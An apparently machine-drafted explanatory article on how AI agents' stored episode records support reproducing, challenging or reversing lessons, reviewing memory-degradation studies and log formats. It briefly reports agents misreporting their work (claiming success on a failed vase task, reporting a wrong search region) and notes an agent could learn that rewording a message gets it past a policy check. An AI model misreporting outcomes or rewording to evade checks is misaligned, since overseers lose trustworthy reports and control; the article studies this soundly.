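# Episode records for learning agents: what must be kept so that a lesson can be reproduced, challenged or reversed

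## What is an episode record, and why would anyone undo a lesson?

An episode record is a stored account of one bounded stretch of an AI agent's activity, usually a single task from start to outcome. A full record covers the state the agent started from, what it saw, what it did, what followed, and which components were active, such as the model version, system prompt and tools. Developers keep such records for debugging and audit, and increasingly use them to teach the agent. A program reads finished episodes, writes down lessons that seem worth knowing, and gives them to the agent on later tasks. Some of these lessons turn out to be wrong, and others become outdated. Someone then has to find out where a lesson came from, whether it holds, and what else would have to be removed with it. How much they can find out depends on what the record contains.

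### From an episode to a lesson

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) uses a very broad definition of an agent from the most widely used AI textbook, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A language-model agent perceives and acts mostly through text. The model receives a description of the situation and writes an action, such as a search query, a few lines of code or a request to a shop's order database. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result as more text, and the loop repeats until the task ends. The means of acting that the program offers the model are called tools.

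The loop is easy to see in ALFWorld, a simulator of household chores in which the agent types one command at a time. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) prints parts of a run in which the agent had to put a kettle on a shelf. The opening observation listed the room's furniture, including nine cabinets, nine drawers and a fridge, but no kettle. The agent went to the first cabinet, and the simulator reported that it was closed. The agent opened it and looked inside. Eventually the agent moved the kettle to a shelf, and the simulator announced the end of the episode. The run took twenty commands and counted as a success.

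A raw trajectory is the unsummarised sequence of observations and actions. WikiTrace, the memory system that Lee and colleagues built, stores it in two files. The shorter file holds the task, the opening observation, the outcome and the number of steps. The longer file holds the command from every turn, the reasoning the model wrote before it, and the simulator's reply.

A lesson is any reusable abstraction drawn from episodes, and the lesson writer is the model or program that draws it (sometimes the agent itself). The kettle run could yield several kinds of lesson. A lesson writer might produce a written rule, such as to open closed cabinets one after another when the object is not in view. It might produce a workflow, which is the sequence of steps with blanks in place of the kettle and the shelf, or a skill in code, such as a function that takes an object's name and searches containers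 until it finds the object. It might just store a conclusion about which cabinet the kettle was in. Or a developer might train the model on the run. This changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so there is no written lesson to read and delete.

These forms are useful at different stages. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), a workflow helps with planning, while a function-level example can help repair a failed tool call. All of them must leave out some details. The survey gives the example of a temporary file path, which identifies the run it came from and is useless in any other. But the same pruning can also remove the assumptions under which the episodes supported the lesson. A workflow learned on one version of a tool may fail on the next, and its text often doesn't indicate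 which version that was.

As lessons age and accumulate, a system may also compress or merge them, together with fresh episodes, into new lessons. This process, called consolidation, adds a step between a lesson and the events behind it, which makes provenance more important. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and how the system produced it, and it is easy to lose. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of putting an agent memory into a product, describes a merging stage that rebuilt each merged guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields. Anything not on the list disappeared without an error message, including the count of how much support each guideline had. A separate fault counted a source twice whenever the language model repeated its index within one merge. The developers now test that consolidation leaves total support unchanged.

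The field takes its vocabulary from psychology. In 1972 Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which concerns dated events in a person's own life, from semantic memory, a person's organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules. DeChant gives the example of remembering a trip to Paris, which is episodic, and remembering that Paris is the capital of France, which is semantic. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, note that Tulving took semantic memory to hold no record of how a person had acquired its contents. Agent researchers usually add procedural memory, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) accordingly sorts stored items into "what happened", "what is known" and "how to act". In these terms the episode record is episodic, and lessons are semantic or procedural, depending on whether the agent uses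 them as facts or as instructions. Agents differ from people in both kinds of memory, however. Tulving came to regard human episodic memory as partly a reconstruction, and in *Episodic Memory* (2002) he made the conscious re-experiencing of the past essential to it. A log involves neither, and its value as evidence depends on its staying as the system wrote it. An agent's developer can also choose whether to keep the link from a lesson to its episodes, whereas Tulving thought human semantic memory kept no such link.

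### The lamp rule

In some ALFWorld tasks, the agent must look at an object under a desk lamp. Lee and colleagues ran these and other tasks with ExpeL, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. In ExpeL, a language model keeps a list of free-form rules and adds, edits or removes rules as it reads successful runs. One rule was to bring the object to the lamp, or make sure it was already there, and turn the lamp on. The task would then be complete, with the object "either on the surface or in your hand".

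That is false, because ALFWorld requires the agent to hold the object. One of the runs behind the rule had already contradicted it. In that run, the lamp was lit from turn 4 with a pencil, the target object, lying beside it on the desk. If the rule were true, the episode would have ended at turn 4, but it continued until the agent picked up the pencil at turn 8. The lesson writer had drawn the rule from several successful runs, and it added the words about the surface in response to the batch that included this one.

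A lesson writer can get this wrong even when it has the counter-evidence, and Lee and colleagues attribute the error to the label. Each run is marked as a success or a failure as a whole, so the lesson writer has to guess which actions led to that result and under what conditions. When the pencil run ended in success, the lamp was lit, the pencil was at the lamp, and the agent was holding the pencil. The order of events in the log distinguishes the pickup, which ended the episode, from the other conditions.

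Later, an agent with the rule in its memory had to look at a vase under the desk lamp. The vase was on the desk. The agent turned on the lamp beside it, declared the task done and failed. Without any memory, the same agent had solved this task in all three attempts. It had no access to the pencil run, so it had nothing to check the rule against.

The evidence that the rule is false is stronger than the evidence that it caused the failure. The pencil log directly contradicts the rule, whereas the causal claim rests on the judgment of a language model that Lee and colleagues used to compare the failed run with a successful one. That judgment is less certain because agents vary from one run to the next, and some failures would have happened anyway.

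### Reproducing, challenging and reversing

If an agent starts afresh with each task, a mistaken inference disappears when the task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how information that persists begins to steer, and sometimes to authorise, actions in situations that nobody had in view when the system stored it. A skill taken from one successful run keeps running where it no longer fits, and a summary several months old can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in the search. The lamp rule was wrong from the day it got its extra words. Other lessons go stale, are applied outside the setting they came from, or enter the memory through an attack. Inspecting the current prompt repairs none of these faults, because they are in what the system has stored. A lesson may also be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as a person's request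 to delete the episode behind it.

A record can help with such a lesson in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

**Reproducing** a lesson means giving the lesson writer the same evidence again and checking whether it writes the same lesson. For the lamp rule, the pencil log would not be enough, because the lesson writer read a batch of runs and was editing an existing list. A fair repetition needs the whole batch, the list as it stood before the edit, the instructions to the lesson writer and the exact model that did the writing. Repeating the process could show whether the words about the surface were a one-off slip or something this model reliably writes from these runs, but not whether they are true. If the lesson writer added the same words on every attempt, the rule would be perfectly reproducible, and agents that followed it would still fail the vase task.

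**Challenging** a lesson means asking whether it is true and where it applies. The pencil log alone is enough to cast serious doubt on the lesson. It shows that the lamp was lit, the pencil was beside it and the episode carried on, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the lesson writer, its instructions or the rest of the batch. But the record has to be detailed. A summary saying that the agent lit the lamp, took the pencil and succeeded would be accurate, but it would leave out turns 4 to 7, which refute the rule.

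The log also supports only a limited challenge. It contradicts the words "on the surface" but not "in your hand", so the rule should be narrowed rather than dropped. The agent in the pencil run lit the lamp before picking up the pencil, so that run by itself cannot show whether the reverse order would have worked as well. One run can disprove a general claim, but establishing what should replace it takes other runs or an experiment.

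A challenge can also fail by rejecting a sound lesson. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) distinguishes a stored item that the agent's history does not support from a valid item whose list of sources is incomplete. In both cases the cited sources give too little support, so a reviewer who checks only those sources cannot tell the two apart. The reviewer also has to search the rest of the history from before the system wrote the item, which is possible only if the system kept that history.

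**Reversing** a lesson means withdrawing it along with anything that no longer has support without it. To find what depends on the lesson, someone has to look at what happened after the system stored it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what supports a conclusion from what merely influenced it, and points out that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The lamp rule did this on the vase task. Someone challenging the rule follows the links of support back to the pencil run, while someone reversing it has to follow its influence forward to the vase run and anything that resulted from that run.

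Lee and colleagues built each memory before the test tasks began and then froze it, so the failed vase run in their comparison led to no new lessons. An agent that kept learning would store that run as another episode, with a lit lamp, a vase on the desk and the label "failure", and a lesson writer might well conclude from it that the lamp in that room does not work. Deleting the lamp rule would leave this new lesson in place, and nothing in its text would connect it with the old mistake. To find it, someone would need to know that the agent had been shown the lamp rule during the vase run, and that the new lesson came from that run. The pencil log contains neither fact, however detailed it is.

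Anyone undoing a lesson also has to decide how much of it to withdraw. An edit added the false words to the rule, so one could restore the earlier wording and keep whatever was sound in it. That works only if the system keeps old versions. If it overwrites its rules in place, the only clean option is to delete the whole rule, including the correct advice to turn on the lamp.

Ding and colleagues treat provenance and recoverability as separate properties of a stored item. Provenance covers the item's source, date and transformations, while recoverability is whether anyone can roll back the things derived from it and the decisions it affected. Recoverability is harder to achieve, partly because some effects occur outside the memory. A mistaken rule in a simulator causes one failed task, but an agent that handles purchases may already have placed an order because of its rule. A person can then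 at most use the record to find the order and try to cancel it.

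## How often are lessons wrong, and does keeping the episodes help?

There is no good general estimate of how many of an agent's lessons are wrong, because researchers have mostly judged lessons by their effect on later tasks. Two preprints from 2026 show that lessons often harm performance on those tasks. Both also find that agents do better when they can use the episodes behind the lessons, although neither establishes how much of the improvement comes from the episodes themselves.

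### What repeated updating does to a memory

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with runs that should teach something useful, because either the agent had succeeded or the researchers had supplied correct solutions. They then varied how the agent learned from these runs. In the one-pass condition, a lesson writer read all the runs at once. In the streaming condition, it read the same runs in batches and revised its lessons after each batch, as an agent in continuous use would. In the episodes-only condition, there was no lesson writer, and the agent received the runs themselves as examples in its prompt.

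On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent used lessons from Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns successful runs into reusable workflows. Its success rate on 50 test episodes fell from 0.64 with workflows from 8 examples to 0.20 with workflows from 128, the same as with no memory. When the runs themselves were used as examples, they stayed useful as their number grew. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth. On ALFWorld, streamed lessons scored 17 to 38 points below lessons that the same lesson writer produced in one pass.

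GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI without memory. In these puzzles, the solver studies pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one into the other. Zhang and colleagues had the model write lessons from the same 19 puzzles, with correct solutions to hand, and then try them again. Its accuracy stayed at or near 100% when it wrote the lessons in one pass, but fell to 52.6% (10 of 19) by the tenth round when it updated them after every puzzle. The paper's abstract reverses the figure, giving 54% as the failure rate. In the body, about 54% is the accuracy and about 46% the failure rate.

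The contrast was smaller over ten repetitions. Streamed lessons still did worse, averaging 55.8%, but lessons from a single pass now averaged only 70.0%. The starting figure of 100% is probably too high as well. In a wider check by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% on all 33 puzzles that it had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. If it could solve the original 19 every time, those puzzles would be among the 33 and would raise the average to at least 79%. The model must therefore have solved some of the 19 by luck, and might have failed them on a second attempt even without any lessons.

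The check on 33 puzzles is better evidence. After one round of lesson writing, average accuracy was 55.1%, hardly a change given that runs varied by about 5 points. But the model now failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs. Bad luck cannot explain this, since a puzzle that the model solves half the time would produce ten straight failures only about once in a thousand tries. The 55.1% average means that the model solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time, compared with at most 63% before. So the lessons helped with some puzzles and made the model fail others every time, but neither effect showed in the average. After ten rounds, the average had dropped to 38.5%, and 13 puzzles went unsolved in every run.

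Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. Each model could freely inspect, revise and delete entries. The figures show accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best checkpoint | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (step 32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (step 64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (step 64) | 22% |
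| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (step 128) | 18% |

Three of the four finished at or below the level they had reached without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain. GPT-5.5's whole improvement was one extra puzzle, worth two points, and the best of several checkpoints will always look good partly by luck. The same problem affects a comparison of seven published memory methods, in which Zhang and colleagues subtract each method's final result from its best. That difference can't be negative, so noise alone would produce some apparent decline. But noise is unlikely to explain the largest drops, such as the 50 points that a method called ACE lost on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps.

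The length of the prompt doesn't explain the decline either. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

### How the lesson writer goes wrong

A lesson writer has to decide which episodes belong together before it can generalise from them, and it often groups them badly. The puzzles came in six families. In one, the rule applies to the largest object in the grid, and in another only to objects inside a frame. A model allowed to keep episodes unchanged took 71 steps, or 568 examples, to build a store that covered all six families. Models required to write lessons after every eight examples routinely merged puzzles from different families.

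Even with the right grouping, a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies. In ALFWorld, moving an object and cleaning it before moving it are separate kinds of task, and Zhang and colleagues found that overgeneral lessons from one interfered with the other. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, they also compared fresh lessons for each task with a single memory built up across all of them. The single memory finished 203 points behind. Entries that a language model labelled as overgeneral accumulated about five times as fast in the single memory.

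The opposite fault appears when the agent sees only a narrow range of tasks. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, the model still solved exact repetitions but failed on simple variations. Its lessons had overfitted, describing the particular puzzles it had seen but not the strategy they shared.

A further experiment tested which step in the updating process lowers accuracy. With ordinary streaming, where the lesson writer can edit old entries, accuracy on new puzzles after 400 steps was 43.2%. When the lesson writer could add and delete entries but not edit them, accuracy was 64.0%. When it could only add entries, accuracy was 50.0%, rising to 70.0% if it also could not see its earlier lessons. So editing old entries reduces accuracy, and so does seeing old lessons while writing new ones, at least when updates are frequent. With batches of eight, hiding the old lessons no longer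 helped.

Examples with correct code, and no lessons, gave 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to information the model loses when it first turns an episode into a lesson. But examples in plain language gave 70.4%, about the same as the best streamed lessons, so the advantage may come from the code. Either way, the order and grouping of the episodes affect which lessons come out, so someone who wants to re-derive a lesson later will need to know both.

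The results for whole episodes are strong on some benchmarks and mixed on others. On ALFWorld, over four repetitions, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with past runs in its prompt, and between 57% and 75% with the three lesson-writing methods. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE's lessons and 70% with the best selection of past runs. The "runs" in these two comparisons were also summaries of individual episodes, so the results show a benefit from keeping episodes separate, but not that an agent needs every line of the log.

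One of the paper's bolder claims is less well supported. According to the abstract, agents that could choose between keeping episodes and writing lessons were twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons. In the ten-run results, however, the agents with a choice led by 49.0% to 43.2% when updates came after every puzzle, and trailed when updates came in batches of 8 or 32.

### Failures on tasks the agent could already do

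An average score can hide harm, as the 33 puzzles showed. Lee and colleagues, who documented the lamp rule, directly study cases where an agent fails with memory on a task that it would solve without memory, which they call memory-induced degradation. Across several memory methods, they collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. The language model that judged the vase failure found the point where each failed run diverged from a successful one and classified the cause.

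The judge traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a memory item that the agent had followed. The item was false in 70 of these cases and sound in the other 114. Of the sound items, 41 did not cover the task, 45 were ones the agent misread or read too much into, and 28 were followed while a better item was available. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171 failures.

In one of the AppWorld cases, a contact named Ronald texted the agent's user to ask them to order socks and request the money from him. The agent did both. It also sent Ronald a confirmation, because its memory contained advice on answering contacts who ask for information by text. The task did not call for a message, and the benchmark failed the run because sending one changed the phone's records. The advice was sound for the tasks it came from, so a reviewer who checked only whether it was true would have passed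 it. According to the judge's labels, even a perfect test of truth would have caught only 70 of the 184 failures.

To measure harm and benefit separately, Lee and colleagues define two rates. For each task, they take the majority outcome of three runs without memory as the reference. Gain is the probability that the agent succeeds with memory on a task where the reference is failure. Regression is the probability that it fails with memory on a task where the reference is success. Written out, with B for the reference outcome, M for the outcome with memory and 1 for success:

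Gain = Pr(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = Pr(M = 0 | B = 1)

To account for chance differences between runs, Lee and colleagues ran the agent three more times without memory and scored those runs against the same references. These reruns had a Regression of 9.7%. A memory system with a Regression of 9% may therefore have caused no failures, or it may have caused some while preventing others that would have happened by chance. The rate alone is not enough to tell which. The three existing methods they tested had Regression rates similar to or higher than that of the reruns.

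### Lessons with their sources attached

WikiTrace keeps three linked layers. The top layer holds the lessons, at most three from each run, with a note of when each applies, which run it came from and whether that run succeeded. Each lesson links to a model's account of why the run turned out as it did, which links to the raw trajectory. The system writes lessons from one run at a time and never edits or merges them. Lessons can therefore contradict each other, and the agent has to choose between them.

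At the start of a task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. The older material is available as read-only files. The prompt tells the agent to open them when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

Lee and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on eight task sets from five benchmarks. The average score was 90.2 with WikiTrace, 87.0 with the same lessons but no sources, and 79.5 with no memory. Regression was 4.5% with sources and 6.5% without, both below the rerun baseline. Gain exceeded its own baseline by 35 points with sources and by 27 without. Using the sources raised the cost per task by 17%.

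The lessons alone accounted for most of the improvement over no memory, 7.5 of the 10.7 points. They also did better than the lessons of the three existing methods, whose averages ranged from 80.3 to 81.7. This may be because WikiTrace never rewrites a lesson, which avoids the editing that did so much damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. For the same reason, its results don't show whether source links would help with a lesson merged from dozens of episodes.

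### How much of the difference comes from the sources?

About half of WikiTrace's 3.2-point advantage over lessons alone comes from two of the eight task sets. Both are from PlanCraft, a test of Minecraft crafting, where scores also varied most between trials. With a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, the advantage was 1.8 points on three task sets. The advantage is small but fairly consistent, since WikiTrace scored higher than lessons alone on every set tested with each model.

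The advantage is harder to attribute to the sources, because the prompts also differ, although Lee and colleagues say at one point that the two conditions differ only in access to the source runs. The WikiTrace prompt warns that a model's account of a failed run is often wrong, and tells the agent never to replay a past run and to take from it only facts that it can check against the present task. In two of the benchmarks, further instructions tell the agent to check that a lesson fits before using it. The comparison agent gets none of this advice, and its list of lessons doesn't show which ones came from failures.

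Some evidence suggests that the extra advice matters. In the three text-based benchmarks, WikiTrace agents that opened no source still beat the comparison agents by 0.6 to 12.4 points, and reported using 19 to 28% fewer lessons. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect on their 19 puzzles. After repeated updates had ruined the memory, they ran an automatic search for a better prompt. The best prompt instructed the model to treat any remembered strategy as a tentative hint, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3% without access to past episodes. Isolating the value of the sources would require giving both agents the same warnings and labels, but only one of them the files.

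Agents in the WikiTrace condition also chose when to open sources. They did so in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, so the runs with and without opened sources differ in other ways too. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the sources were useful. WikiTrace led by 17.3 points when agents looked for a particular fact, such as the wording of a command, because an action had failed, and by 3.4 points when they were making routine checks.

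Language models assigned these categories, and the causes of the 355 failures, based on the agents' stated reasoning. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning may differ from what produced the outcome. Two judges agreed fairly well on why an agent opened a source (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77) but less well on how the agent then used it (0.46), and a third judge broke ties. The 52% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

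### Episodes can mislead too

Zhang and colleagues mostly gave their agents good episodes, but an agent in use also accumulates bad ones. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store each task with their own solution and retrieve the most similar records as examples for new tasks. The closer a new task was to a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This "experience-following behaviour", as they call it, helps when the stored solution is right, but when it is wrong the agent tends to repeat the error. If the system then stores the new output, the agent has two bad examples to retrieve for later tasks.

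One of the agents answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches health records. It answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 examples, and 13.0% when it stored everything it did. Accuracy rose to 31.4% when a language model decided what to store, and to 38.9% under a stricter rule that stored only solutions matching the known answer. For a driving agent, the language model's selection did worse than the fixed memory, scoring 37.0% compared with 40.5%. That agent scored 32.5% when it stored everything and 50.9% under the stricter rule. The choice made little difference for the third agent, which detects network attacks. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards, and a deployed agent seldom has known answers to filter by.

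This is a problem with showing bad episodes to the agent, not a reason to delete them. A failed run can be a poor example and still be the best evidence against a lesson. In Lee and colleagues' tests on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failed runs alone led to better scores than lessons from successful runs alone. But agents given those lessons without the source runs also failed the most tasks that they could previously do.

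The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), adds that even runs that appear correct can make misleading examples. It proposes using the results of later tasks as free labels for the quality of stored items. A system can do that only if it has recorded which items the agent was given for each task.

### The case for writing lessons anyway

Zhang and colleagues themselves do not regard accumulating episodes as a long-term answer, because raw histories grow without limit and an agent cannot easily combine parts of several to solve a new problem. Their padding test suggests that a very long prompt need not ruin accuracy, but an agent that kept only episodes would still have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens for every task. WikiTrace puts all its lessons into the prompt, which is feasible with the 141 lessons in its ALFWorld example but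 would not be with a memory many times larger.

Episodes also transfer less readily than general lessons. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a trade-off between precise matching and the reach of errors. An episode helps most when it closely resembles the new task, and as the collection grows, runs that look alike but call for different decisions compete for retrieval. A general lesson takes fewer resources to use. It also covers more situations, so a mistake in it does damage in more of them. Zhang and colleagues' puzzle test was favourable to episodes in this respect because the new puzzles came from the same six families as the stored examples, so a close match was always available.

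According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning*, however, an agent that stores an episode can decide later whether it illustrates a general rule, which is useful for rare events that have happened only once. Later processing cannot reliably recover details that the system did not record at the start. Waiting also seems to produce better lessons. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, lesson writers that updated after every puzzle reached 43.2% accuracy after 400 steps, while those that updated after every 32 puzzles reached 59.0%. The model did better still, at 76.6%, when its prompt contained the solved puzzles themselves.

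## What must the record contain, and who should write it?

A lesson writer can use only what the system logged at the time, so a developer has to choose the record's fields in advance. One way to choose is to ask, for each possible field, which false lesson would go undetected without it. By this test, ten kinds of information belong in the record. Published record formats each cover some of them, and their designers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. It also matters who writes the entries, because an agent's account of its own run can be wrong.

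### Ten fields and the errors they expose

The record should hold observations as the agent received them. Suppose a shop's database returns fifty orders, but the program around the model passes on only the first twenty to save space. The agent reports that a customer never ordered a kettle, although the kettle was the thirtieth order. If the record held only the database's full reply, a lesson writer would blame carelessness and tell the agent to read long results twice. A record of the text that reached the model would show that the kettle order was missing from it.

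*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) applies the same principle to retrieved documents. Its format, the Agent Execution Record, lists the passages that entered the model's context and leaves out those the agent could have looked up but didn't. It identifies each passage by a code, which is not enough if someone later edits the passage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds a hash of each source, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. If the hash shows that a passage has changed, a stored copy is still needed to see what the agent read.

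The record must include the starting state of the environment, which is easy to overlook. If the lamp had already been on when the episode began, picking up the pencil would have ended the episode at once. A lesson writer could then conclude that the lamp is irrelevant, and no one could detect the mistake from the list of actions alone.

For a similar reason, it is worth recording what was available in the agent's memory as well as what entered its context. In some of the failures that Lee and colleagues collected, the agent followed a sound lesson while a better one was available. A reviewer can't see this from a record of only what the agent retrieved, and might decide that the memory had no good advice on the task and add a duplicate, when the fault was in the search. A version number for the whole memory is enough to show what was available, provided the system keeps its old versions.

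The record must contain the exact arguments of each action. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. A lesson writer relying on the agent's report could draw the unsupported conclusion that Montreal had no faults that day. A command can also be changed or stopped on its way from the model to the machine, so the Flight Recorder stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran.

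An outcome means little unless the record also names who or what judged it. In the failed vase run, the agent reported the task as done, but the simulator marked it as not done. If the log had recorded the agent's verdict as the outcome, the run would have counted as further evidence for the lamp rule.

The record should also include the scorer's criteria. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accidentally overwrote six deliberately damaged test files while repairing a software library. The agent later made new damaged files, which the library rejected just as it had rejected the originals. The run still failed because the scorer compared the files' contents, which did not match. A scorer that tested only the library's behaviour would have passed the run, and a lesson that such files can safely be remade by hand would have looked sound.

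Retrieved lessons need version numbers because their text changes. If someone corrects the lamp rule after the vase run, and the run's log says only that the agent had "the lamp rule" in its prompt, a later reader would see the corrected text beside the failed run and wrongly conclude that agents ignore good advice.

The active modules include safety filters, whose effects can easily be mistaken for features of the task. Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks with and without a monitor that reviewed each action before it ran. The success rate was 62.2% without the monitor and 34.1% with it. Someone who compared the runs without knowing about the monitor might conclude that the model had become worse at engineering. The monitor also blocked the action under review whenever the monitor crashed or gave an unreadable reply, so an agent could wrongly learn that a command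 is forbidden because of a fault in the monitor.

Sampling settings control how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. They help a reader judge whether a success was luck, but results can vary even when the settings are fixed. Zhuang and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and strategy three times with the temperature, the main randomness setting, at zero. All three runs ended with the same verdict in 490 of 656 combinations (74.7%). The variation in the rest came from the tools and the timing of file operations as well as from the model. A lesson that one method beats another may therefore reflect a single lucky run, so the record should include the other attempts along with the settings.

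Timestamps let readers identify lessons that have expired. For example, "The third database server is down" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Timing also matters when an agent issues two tool calls at once. The log has to list one before the other, so a lesson writer may infer that the first must precede the second. The Flight Recorder can tag such calls as concurrent so that readers don't mistake logging order for a dependency.

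Finally, the record should show who authorized the agent's actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log omits the approval, an agent learning from the episode could conclude that rewording a message is enough to get it past the check.

Here is a short record of the vase run. Only the events come from Lee and colleagues' account. The identifiers, versions, times and exact commands are illustrative.

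```
Episode         vase-031, 12 May 2026, 14:02:07 to 14:02:31 UTC
Task            Look at the vase under the desk lamp
Authority       Started by the test program; may act only in the simulator
Modules         Model M build 12, system prompt 7, simulator tools 3,
                no adapters, no loaded skills, no safety filter
Sampling        Temperature 0, no fixed seed
Start state     Snapshot 9c41: vase on desk, lamp off, agent holding nothing
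Memory state    Rule list, version 18
Retrieved       Lamp rule, version 3 (full text stored with this record)
Step 1          Action: go to desk 1
                Delivered: the desk holds a lamp and a vase
Step 2          Action: use desk lamp 1
                Delivered: the lamp is on
Step 3          Action: declare the task done
                Delivered: episode over
Outcome         Failure, scored by the simulator's goal test, version 2
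Agent's claim   Success
```

Anyone who withdraws version 3 of the lamp rule can find this run by searching for that version. The snapshot would let someone repeat the run from the same position, but with the vase in the agent's hand. The words "no safety filter" are useful because a missing line could mean either that no filter ran or that nobody logged one. Nian and colleagues see the same ambiguity in whole phases of a run, such as retries and approvals, and suggest that systems may need to mark explicitly where each phase begins and ends.

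### What the published formats cover

The Agent Execution Record is meant for studying how agents reason across many investigations, such as diagnoses of database faults. The Flight Recorder is meant for disputes over what an agent did. AgentRewind is meant to let an agent return to an earlier point in a task and try again. The table compares the fields that the three papers describe or show in their samples.

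| Field | Agent Execution Record | Agent Flight Recorder | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Tool outputs, codes of retrieved passages | Tool results, hashes of sources | Full text of each model request |
| Starting state | Service and region | Type of environment, such as production | File snapshot before each call |
| Actions | Tool and input | Proposed action and executed command | Tool and arguments |
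| Outcome | Agent's verdict and confidence | Effects of each action | Result of each call, file snapshot after it |
| Active modules | Agent, model and prompt versions | Hashes of agent, tools and skills; policy version | Model, tool descriptions |
| Sampling settings | None shown | None described | Yes |
| Time | Step order and durations | Timestamps and a counter | Call order and durations |
| Authority | Chain of delegation, permissions | Policy checks, approvals, delegation | None described |

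AgentRewind keeps the most complete account of state. It writes one record for every model call and tool call, and links each record to snapshots of the agent's working folder before and after the call. Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest that the conversation and the files need to match. With full rewinding, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.8% of the tasks. When rewinding restored the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% the model reached without rewinding.

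AgentRewind's snapshots leave out passwords and similar secrets. They also cover only the working folder, so AgentRewind cannot undo a network request or a change to an outside service. The format cannot record approvals, which makes it a poor basis for lessons about what an agent is allowed to do.

The Agent Execution Record gives a fuller account of how the agent reached its conclusion. It keeps each version of the agent's plan, with a pointer to the step that prompted the revision, and its verdict lists the supporting steps and the hypotheses the agent rejected. Vispute and Kadam estimate that a ten-step investigation would take 25 to 130 kilobytes in this form, compared with about 560 kilobytes for the cumulative snapshots that a popular agent framework saves. They base the estimate on a stylised example and call it preliminary.

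Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and looked for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the dedicated field returned only the correct match. The comparison favours their format because they wrote the queries themselves and compared it with a basic keyword search.

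None of the three papers describes a field for the version of the agent's whole memory, although AgentRewind's snapshots would include a memory stored in the working folder. As described, the formats also don't record what input the lesson writer received when it later turned the episodes into lessons, so that input needs a separate record.

A missing field can do more damage than missing episodes. Nian and colleagues make this precise with a formal model. They write a run as

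X = (A, S, ψ, ρ)

where A is the set of components and people involved, S is the sequence of steps, ψ labels the phase of each step, and ρ gives the chain of responsibility behind it. Each step has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context:

sᵢ = (typeᵢ, inᵢ, outᵢ, tᵢ, ctxᵢ)

The record is L = (R, σ), where R is the list of entries and σ is whatever protects them from alteration. Each rule that an auditor might check requires certain fields. If one of those fields is missing from every step relevant to the rule, the auditor's answer is "undecidable", however many steps the record contains.

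Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definitions, but it has practical consequences for lessons. To test the claim that a task is complete once the lamp is lit and the object is "on the surface", a reader needs to know the lamp's state, the object's position and whether the episode had ended, all at the same turn. If the record stores only the final result, even a thousand runs can't settle the claim. The formal condition is only a minimum, because it counts a field as present if any relevant step recorded it. A log with the lamp's state at turn 1 and the pencil's position at turn 8 would meet the condition but would not be enough to test the claim.

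The model gives two measures that developers often confuse. Coverage is the share of relevant steps that appear in the record. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields kept for those steps. A log that contains the name of every tool but none of the arguments has perfect coverage and very low fidelity.

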